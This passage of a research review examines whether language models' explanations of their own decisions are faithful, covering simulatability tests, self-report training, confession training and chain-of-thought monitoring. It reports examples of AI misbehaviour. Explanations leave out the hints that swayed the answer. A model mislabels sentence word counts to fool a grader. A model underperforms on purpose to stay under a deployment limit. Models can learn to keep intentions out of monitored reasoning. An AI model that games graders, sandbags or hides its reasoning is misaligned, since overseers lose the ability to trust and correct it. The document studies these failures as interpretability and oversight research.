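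On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Explanations that the models wrote before answering were no more precise than those they wrote afterward. Precision also had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.01 or 0.02, compared with nearly 0.4 between different raters' scores). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make them any more useful for predicting its behaviour.

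A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, though, unless we know how well readers would have done without the explanation. The models got about 76% of the original questions right. If the related questions were about as hard, a reader who knew the answers and always predicted that the model would be correct would have scored nearly as well.

Some of the related questions were also poor tests of the explanations. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a reader has to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, and a wrong guess about that doesn't show that the explanation was bad.

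### Measuring what the explanation adds

Mayne and colleagues, who took the dollar-bill example from the earlier study, designed their own test to avoid both problems. They also wanted a measure that would keep working as newer models learn to ignore planted hints. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The pairs came in equal numbers from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and dilemmas for self-driving cars. Outside the dilemmas, both cases in a pair were existing records from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. The test runs like this:

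1. The model answers the first case and explains its answer.
2. A second language model, called the predictor, sees both cases and the answer to the first. It predicts how the model will answer the second.
3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The model answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The researchers used five different predictors and averaged their results. They call their measure Normalized Simulatability Gain:

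gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors' accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30 = 0.33, so the explanations removed a third of the errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives a gain of 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.30, almost as much, because there were fewer errors to remove. A gain of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative gain means the predictors did better without them.

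| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11% to 37%. The smallest models did worst, but above a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, had the highest gain. For the Qwen models, the researchers could also give the predictors the full chain of thought instead of the explanation. The chain of thought helped less, possibly because it was more than five times as long and did not single out the factors that mattered.

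The gain varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on the diabetes records but only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, meaning a predictor did worse with that model's explanations than without them.

The predictors were language models, so these figures don't show how much a person would learn from the same explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also compared predictions made with and without explanations, using human readers as well as language models. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

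### How much of the gain needs self-knowledge?

Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the model to change its answer too often. When the model kept its answer, predictors without an explanation wrongly predicted a change between 17% and 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. Explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. A firm argument for the first answer could have this effect whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer. The two strongest predictors, which made this mistake least, also gained least. Their normalized gains work out to about 23%, compared with 33% to 36% for the other three.

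Mayne and colleagues tested whether any reasonable explanation would help predict a model's behavior as well as the model's own. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They compared the three best models in each family.

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations | Difference in percentage points |
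|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

An example from the staff-turnover data shows how a model's own explanation can help. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. In a second case, the employee had been there longer and had more education, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors correctly predicted the model's answer in this case when they had its own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

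In every model family, a model's own explanations improved predictions of its behavior more than another model's explanations did. The advantage is too consistent to be chance, but it is small. Explanations from another model, which had no access to the first model's internal activity, produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. For the GPT-5 models, the difference is roughly one more correct prediction in every 100.

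Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as privileged access, but their test is easier to pass than the one Nisbett and Wilson proposed, because the other model was explaining its own answer and had not studied the first model. An outsider who had seen a few thousand of the first model's decisions might write a better explanation than either model did. In a summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that a model may have learned facts about its own habits during training without being able to inspect the process behind a particular answer. The experiments on introspection face the same difficulty.

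### When all five predictors are wrong

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2's answer about the four men and four women was one of these explanations. A predictor who believed the model's stated principle of not taking active measures would expect the car to go straight regardless of who was in the road, but the model chose to swerve when the genders were swapped.

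The rate probably overstates how often the explanation caused a wrong prediction, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have predicted correctly before reading it. Some of the second cases may have been hard to predict with or without the explanation, and in others the model may have changed its answer by chance.

On the income data, predictors were more likely to go wrong when the two people differed in education or occupation. Differences in race, sex or age did not affect the error rate, although one might expect more misleading explanations there because developers train models not to sound prejudiced. This is reassuring about the average case, but in one pair Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its income prediction when race and marital status changed, and its explanation had mentioned neither. Both features changed at once, so the pair can't show which of them mattered.

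The method cannot score some of GPT-5.2's explanations. In one dilemma with five deaths on either side, the model wrote that it was choosing Case 1 arbitrarily, only because it had to choose. If that is true, its answers should split about evenly when it is asked the same question many times, but the researchers collected only one answer per question.

### Changing the stated reason itself

This test doesn't control how the records in each pair differ. Other researchers choose a particular concept or reason and change it.

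In work described by Mayne and colleagues, Matton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' explanations reflect the concepts that influence their answers. A language model lists the concepts in a question and the values each could take, then rewrites the question with one concept changed at a time. A tester can see how much each change affects the answer and whether the explanation gives that concept similar weight. Matton and colleagues found that explanations were less faithful on ethical questions, which fits the poor results on the driving dilemmas.

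Changing only one concept is a good way to isolate a cause, but it can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to their own data, one resulting case was a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about her may be a poor predictor of its answers about real patients. Single changes also miss factors that work in combination, such as the debt and missed-payment rules, either of which would have led to the loan applicant's refusal.

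In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small language models a question and several candidate answers, each with a short profile. The model chose one, then named a candidate it had ruled out and the fact missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi tested this explanation by adding a sentence with the missing fact and asking the question again from scratch.

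In one example, the question was whether the director of *The Hole* or the director of *Nootrukku Nooru* died later. Llama 3.1 8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for ruling out another film on the list, *The Hole in the Wall*, was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a false sentence to that profile, adapted from another film's, saying that the director died in 2010. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. It kept its original choice when he instead added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football, and when he added either sentence to the profile of a film the model had not mentioned.

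Few of the other examples were as clear. The table shows the number of questions on which only one of the two sentences switched the model's choice to the rejected candidate.

| Run | Questions compared | Only the missing fact moved the choice | Only the irrelevant sentence moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four candidates | About 380 | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four candidates | About 310 | 10 | 6 |
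| First three models, six candidates | About 550 | 32 | 15 |

The missing fact did better in all three runs, but after Rastogi corrected for making twelve comparisons, only the first row was statistically significant. His clearest result came from the six-candidate run, where he added the same irrelevant sentence either to the rejected candidate or to one the model had never mentioned. The model changed its choice only when the sentence was added to the rejected candidate on 36 questions, and only when it was added to the unmentioned one on 9. This difference had nothing to do with the content of the model's reason. The candidate a model names as rejected is probably its second choice, so almost any change to that candidate may be enough to change the model's answer.

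The inserted facts also read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences. In the first run, the effect was weaker and no longer reliable on the one-third of questions where the two were closest in naturalness. Rastogi also found that, in 17% of the responses he could check, his program for reading the model's choice had returned the option the model had just rejected. Without correcting this error, he would have had six significant results instead of four.

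The six models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and came from only about three independent lines of development. About 32% of their specific complaints were that a profile lacked a fact it actually contained. Larger models might behave quite differently. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

If the model had kept its choice after the edit, that would not have settled whether the missing date was one of its reasons. *The Hole in the Wall* was not one of the two films in the question, which was a much better reason to reject it and might have been enough by itself.

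### Asking the model for the smallest change

A tester can also ask the model what it would take to change its answer. If the bank's model tells the applicant that her debt payments would have had to be as low as 39% of her income for approval, she can submit an application with that figure. The claim is false if the model refuses her again. It is also false, though less obviously, if the model approves her but would have done so at 43%, in which case she would have paid off more debt than she needed to.

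In 2025, Harry Mayne and a different group of co-authors studied such self-generated counterfactuals, which their paper's title calls unreliable. According to Rastogi, they had the model write the edit and then looked at how large the edit was.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, such as a film review, as positive or negative, then edited it as little as possible to reverse that verdict. The edit succeeded if the model gave the opposite verdict when it classified the new version. Larger models succeeded much more often, with each doubling in size adding about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

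In one version, the researchers told the model to first identify the key reasons for its verdict and then change those. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, so they looked like better explanations, but they reversed the verdict less often. Kalyvas and colleagues think these edits reflect what the prompt asked for more than what drove the model's decision.

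A high success rate at editing film reviews to reverse its own verdicts is weak evidence that a model has self-knowledge. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would reverse the verdict of almost any competent classifier, and a model can learn that from film reviews. Larger models are also better at writing such edits and at classifying the result. A model's edits would show knowledge of its own verdicts in particular only if they reversed those verdicts more often than another model's edits did.

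### Accurate predictions from a false reason

A false explanation can still be an excellent guide to a model's behaviour. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone from certain postcodes and ignores debt, but explains every refusal by citing high debt. In the bank's files, people in those postcodes usually have high debts. An observer follows the explanation and uses debt to predict the outcomes of 100 related applications.

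| | Applications | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| High debt and a refused postcode, or neither | 90 | 90 |
| One without the other | 10 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 90 |

If the observer would have got 70 right without the explanation, the gain is 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67. This is almost twice the highest overall gain that Mayne and colleagues measured for any model, even though the explanation names a factor the model never used. The error is visible in the ten applications in the second row but not in the average. A tester who suspects that the postcode matters should score those ten separately, or write more applications like them.

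Using existing records avoids impossible patients but preserves the correlations that let a false reason predict the model's behavior well. Editing the records can break those correlations, but it may produce cases the model would never be given. The limit of two changed features helps somewhat, because some pairs will differ in debt but not in postcode.

The results with other models' explanations suggest that this worry is not just theoretical. A Claude model's explanation of its own answer doesn't describe how GPT-5.2 reached the same answer, yet such explanations produced most of the gain. Both models learned from similar text and may well use similar criteria, so one model's explanation could be roughly true of the other, but the predictions alone can't show whether it is.

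An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone predict what the model will do. "I considered your debts, your income and your employment history" may be true, but an applicant at 43% can't predict from it whether she will get the loan. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of a complete list of a network's weights, which is faithful by definition, and nobody can predict anything by reading it. If a model chooses at random, "I chose at random" is a faithful explanation, but an observer who believes it can predict the choice no better than chance.

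Which of these failures matters depends on who is using the explanation. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off a loan will help can use any explanation that predicts well for people in her position, even if it doesn't describe how the model decides. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank refuses people because of their address can't rely on an explanation's average accuracy over thousands of applications, because the evidence may be in the few where address and debt would lead to different decisions.

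### Do such tests suit language models at all?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that they don't. In their view, methods that change the input and watch the output rest on assumptions that language models violate:

- The same input can produce different answers on different runs, so a changed answer may be due to chance.
- Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also change the answer.
- Taking out one part of an input to measure its importance assumes that the parts contribute independently. A model may also ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models go on labelling a text as positive or negative after a researcher has removed every word that expresses a feeling.

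They add that unnatural text can lead a model to refuse to answer, and that text written by a language model may contain patterns that other models can exploit. A footnote in their paper sets simulatability aside as a concept derived from faithfulness and plausibility. But a simulatability test also compares answers to different inputs, so most of these complaints apply to it too.

To test how much randomness in a model's answers limits prediction, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the second cases many times, then calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knew each model's most common answer. For Qwen 3 32B, this predictor would reach a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from the explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore limits prediction, but most of the shortfall has some other cause. The researchers also tried three wordings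 of the prompt with Qwen 3 32B, and the gain stayed between 26% and 30%.

The method also doesn't assume that features contribute independently. A test can change two features at once, and an explanation that describes how they interact should help the predictor. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that the test gives the right result for models that ignore the input. If an explanation credits a feature and the answer stays the same without it, that is evidence against the explanation. A faithful explanation would have shown that the details hardly mattered, so an observer could have predicted the unchanged answer.

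This reply works best for yes-or-no decisions about tabular records, where it is easy to find real cases that differ in only one or two features. Most chatbot conversations have no such records, so someone has to write the related cases. When Mayne and colleagues extended their method to questions about social stereotypes, a language model wrote the related cases, and the gains for the two models tested were only 9.4% and 2.9%. The explanations may have been worse on that subject, as they were on the driving dilemmas, or the answers to the artificial questions may have been harder to predict. Rastogi's experiment has a similar weakness, since part of its effect may come from how naturally the inserted sentences read.

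## Can models be trained to report their reasons accurately?

Ordinary training rewards an accurate self-report only when it also makes a good explanation. Developers can instead measure what influenced an output, then train the model to state the result. The bank could do it like this:

1. Change one thing in an application, such as the postcode, and label it as influential if the verdict changes and as not influential otherwise.
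2. Train the model to cite the postcode when it was influential and leave it out when it was not.
3. Test the model on applications, and preferably on kinds of factor, that the training did not include.

Two methods are common for step 2. Fine-tuning shows the model examples of correct statements and adjusts its weights to make such statements more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanations, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

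The ground-truth labels in step 1 can come from several places. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) trained known preferences into its models. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) and *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) added text to questions and checked whether the answers changed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also changed the network's internal activity.

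| | Models explained | What training taught the model to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Plunkett and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | The numerical weight of each preference |
| Hase and Potts | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters | Reasoning that lets another model predict the answer to a changed question |
| Cheah and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | An explanation that mentions the added text only if it changed the answer |
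| Li and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B | A description of internal activity, or of what a change would do to the output |

### Preferences that researchers put there

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision-makers, each with one type of choice to make. "Macbeth", for example, chose between condos. The options always differed on five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each. The decision-maker picks the option with the higher total:

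total = sum of (weight × value of the attribute)

Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for natural light and −60 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in these attributes. The first has values of 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceiling height, so it scores 72 − 48 = 24. The second has values of 0.5 and 0.1, so it scores 40 − 6 = 34. Macbeth therefore chooses the second condo, which is darker and has lower ceilings.

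The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices per decision-maker without showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights the models had learned from a fresh set of choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not seen the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

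Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports of preferences that the researchers had not planted, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. For these preferences, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

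The cereal result is closer to what a loan applicant needs, because nobody plants the bank's lending criteria in this way. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because an outsider might guess ordinary cereal preferences fairly well from common sense, and the examples may only have taught the models to use the scale better. A second model trained on the same reports would have been a useful comparison.

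The researchers don't claim that the models introspect. Learning Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth correctly without inspecting how they choose. If so, later training could change the choices but not the description, leaving it out of date like canned text. All of the tests involved weighing attributes, so they don't show whether the skill extends to other kinds of decision.

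### Training a model to admit that a hint mattered

Mayne and colleagues suggested using simulatability as a training goal, and Hase and Potts do this. They add a hint, such as the user's opinion, to a question, and a model reasons and answers. Another model, the simulator, reads this reasoning and predicts the answer the first model would give without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence plainly, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. Training then makes the successful text more likely and the failed text less likely. The model can still follow hints, as long as its reasoning shows that it does.

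In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat her husband's last donut and said they thought the answer was no. Without that remark, gpt-oss-120b answered yes. With it, the model answered no both before and after training. Before training, it mentioned the user's opinion in passing in its reasoning, then justified its answer by arguing that the offence was minor. After training, it called the act inconsiderate but wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

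On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the share of influential hints that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. If a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint influenced the answer, and assumes a 3% false-alarm rate throughout, seeing no sign of a hint in the reasoning would lower that chance only to 48% before training, but to 12% after it.

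The skill carried over to hints and datasets not used in training. On new hints, a combined score for catching influence and avoiding false alarms rose from 35% to 70% for the largest Qwen model. But for hints that argued against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. When the researchers trained on ordinary related questions instead of hints, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about two percentage points. Neither type of training helped with the other. A postcode on a loan form doesn't suggest an answer the way a hint does, so a bank couldn't assume that a model trained to report the influence of hints would also report using postcodes.

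Cheah and colleagues tested separately whether models can recognize an influence on their answers and whether they disclose it. They inserted a random word or someone's opinion ("My teacher believes the answer is A") into the prompt and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They then fine-tuned models to say yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed the answer. They report that the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which training produced Llama's scores, so Llama's exact figures are uncertain. For Qwen, the tables show a rise from −0.05 to 0.59 on opinions, but only 0.13 on new datasets. After this training, the models still didn't disclose the influence when they explained their answers, and often wrote that the inserted word had not affected the decision.

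The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the explanations themselves. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that made no difference, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions were influential, so a model could not score well by always or never mentioning them. The table shows the correlation between an insertion's influence and whether the explanation mentioned it.

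| Insertion and model | Before training | After training, same datasets | After training, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, Llama | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Opinion, Qwen | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Random word, Llama | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Random word, Qwen | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Disclosure of opinions transferred to new datasets, very well in Qwen's case, while disclosure of random words hardly transferred at all. Learning about one type of insertion also did little for the other. The clearest exception was Llama, which scored 0.18 on random words after training on opinions, compared with 0.05 before. (The paper's text describes this transfer as running in the opposite direction.)

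These scores count mentions, which is a low standard. One question was about what Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions, would do next. Inserting the odd word "tutorially" changed Llama's answer. The trained model explained that Remy would carry on without worrying whether the directions were accurate or "organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it included the word, but a reader would not learn from it that the word had changed the answer.

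### Self-knowledge or general knowledge?

A model could pass such tests by learning when hints usually change its answers. If they mostly do so on hard questions, the model could report that a hint influenced it whenever a question looks hard. An outsider could learn the same rule, because it requires no information about how the model reached a particular answer.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model to explain the first. In one task, the explaining model had to predict what would happen if researchers ran a network on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". In another, it had to predict how removing a hint would affect a multiple-choice answer. A prediction counted as correct only if it correctly stated both whether the answer changed and what the new answer was. The table shows the results for explaining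 Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Qwen, trained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing internal activity | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |

Without training, Qwen hardly ever predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, although the removal changed it in about half of the cases. The trained Llama model did far better, so a different model can learn much of what is needed to do well on these tests. After training, Qwen outperformed Llama by 25 percentage points on hints, which suggests that it used something more. It may have worked out how it would answer without the hint, the kind of self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed. Self-simulation would help the applicant find out whether her postcode changed the verdict, even if she learned nothing about the steps in between.

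The third task was to describe what a given pattern of activity inside Llama 3.1 8B responds to, such as city names. Llama's descriptions scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen's 70, but two close relatives of Llama scored 77. This result would not count as introspection under the strict standard from the grammar experiments, which compares a model with a nearly identical one. The descriptions treated as correct also came from an automated labelling method, so training taught models to reproduce that method's output, including its mistakes.

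Training on these labelled patterns helped the models describe other kinds of internal activity. But the researchers trained a separate explainer for each of the three tasks, so the results don't show whether learning to describe activity helps a model predict the effect of a hint.

### When training the report changes the decision

The bank model uses the same weights to make decisions and explain them, so training its explanations can also change its decisions. Suppose the researchers measured the postcode's influence before training and found that it pushed an application towards refusal, but after training it no longer does. If the model still cites the postcode, its explanation matches the earlier measurement but is no longer accurate.

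Cheah and colleagues took their labels from the original model and did not update them. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from decisions drifting towards the old labels, but did not measure this. Hase and Potts mixed ordinary answers into the training to keep decisions stable, and accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points. Even so, on two of their four sets of ordinary related questions, prediction improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict. A simulator that saw only the original answer, without the reasoning, also improved.

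Li and colleagues avoided drift by leaving the model they were explaining unchanged and training a copy to explain it. A bank could do the same, using a fixed model to make lending decisions and a trained copy to write the letters to applicants. The explanations would then come from a different model than the decisions, and the bank would have to repeat its measurements and retrain the copy after every update to the lending model.

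Changing the model's decisions may also be desirable. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could instead train a model's behaviour to match its explanations. If the bank's model attributes every refusal to debt but also uses postcodes, the bank could make the explanations true by training the model to stop using postcodes.

### Confessing to broken instructions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report when it breaks instructions. After the model answers, the developers ask it for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate model grades the confession only for honesty, and this grade never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that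 it cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even though some of the counts were wrong, a trick that could fool a careless grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

In confession training, a scoring model judges the evidence in the confession, so the method doesn't depend on measured influence or on labels showing whether the model really complied. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect this to produce honesty. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a genuine attempt passes 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time. The trick earns more reward. But a model that used it can easily show how, and if the scoring model accepts that admission more than half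 the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than a lie that works half the time.

OpenAI tested this with a scoring model that was bad at counting words. The model being trained learned to fool the scoring model with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure to comply.

A commenter in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that a confession of "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the answer itself. The argument for honesty depends on admissions being easy to check, so it is weakest for faults that neither the scoring model nor a person would find. The commenter expects confessions to help with today's models but much less with far more capable ones.

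OpenAI reports that the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The wording suggests that this is a share of all answers. If so, the share of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model did so in half of its answers and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

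A model can also learn to admit what it did without explaining why. In one test, the model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. After confession training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay under the limit. Anyone with the answer key can confirm that the answers were wrong, but the transcript may contain nothing that confirms the motive.

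The two can overlap. If the bank instructs its model to ignore postcodes, an honest confession has to include whether the postcode influenced the decision. The scoring model could not check this from the application and the refusal alone, so the bank would have to change the postcode and run its model again.

Barak and colleagues compared confessions with chains of thought on tests that measure the influence of hints and biases. A model looking for these influences often did worse when given the confession than when given the chain of thought, though the confession sometimes helped. The researchers also note that a confessing model can draw on the internal activity behind its answer, but they had not yet tested whether it confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's.

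### Why OpenAI tries to keep graders away from the reasoning

Confession training rewards a separate text and doesn't reward the chain of thought. Suppose the bank's developers also rewarded the chain of thought, and their graders penalized any paragraph that gave a postcode as a reason for refusal. To avoid the penalty, the model could stop using postcodes or just stop mentioning them, and a grader who sees only the chain of thought would reward both equally.

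A reader might start out believing there is a 50% chance that the postcode affected a refusal. If the model mentions the postcode in 40% of the refusals that the postcode affected, and never in the others, then reasoning that doesn't mention it lowers the reader's estimate to 38%. If training cuts that 40% to 5% without changing the decisions, the same omission lowers the estimate only to 49%, so the model's reasoning would look fairer but be less informative about whether the postcode mattered.

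According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), reasoning that developers have not graded may contain information that training rewards the model for keeping out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. For this reason, OpenAI aims to keep the chain of thought hidden from the models that score transcripts during reinforcement learning. The company expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make it less useful for monitoring.

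OpenAI has not always kept to this. It disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning during part of the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI analyzed the effects and found no clear loss of useful information in the reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In an outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agrees with this analysis.

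Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported exposing about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward calculation while training Claude Mythos. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

Reinforcement learning in general seems to be less of a problem. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* finds that reinforcement learning at the scale developers now use does not appear to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. This finding does not rule out harm from training that grades the reasoning directly.

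Hase and Potts reward the chain of thought for agreeing with a measurement rather than for looking good. Leaving out an influential hint lowers the model's reward, which removes the incentive to hide it. This protection covers only the factors that the researchers vary. A model could learn to mention every hint and still leave postcodes out of its reasoning, and readers who had seen it mention the hints might be too ready to conclude that postcodes played no part. Li and colleagues warn of this kind of over-reliance, and say that where the stakes are high, developers must always check self-reports against more rigorous tests.

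Plunkett and colleagues propose training a model to describe its internal operations in separate reports, without rewarding the chain of thought itself. They hope this would make the chain of thought more faithful, but they have not yet tested whether it does.
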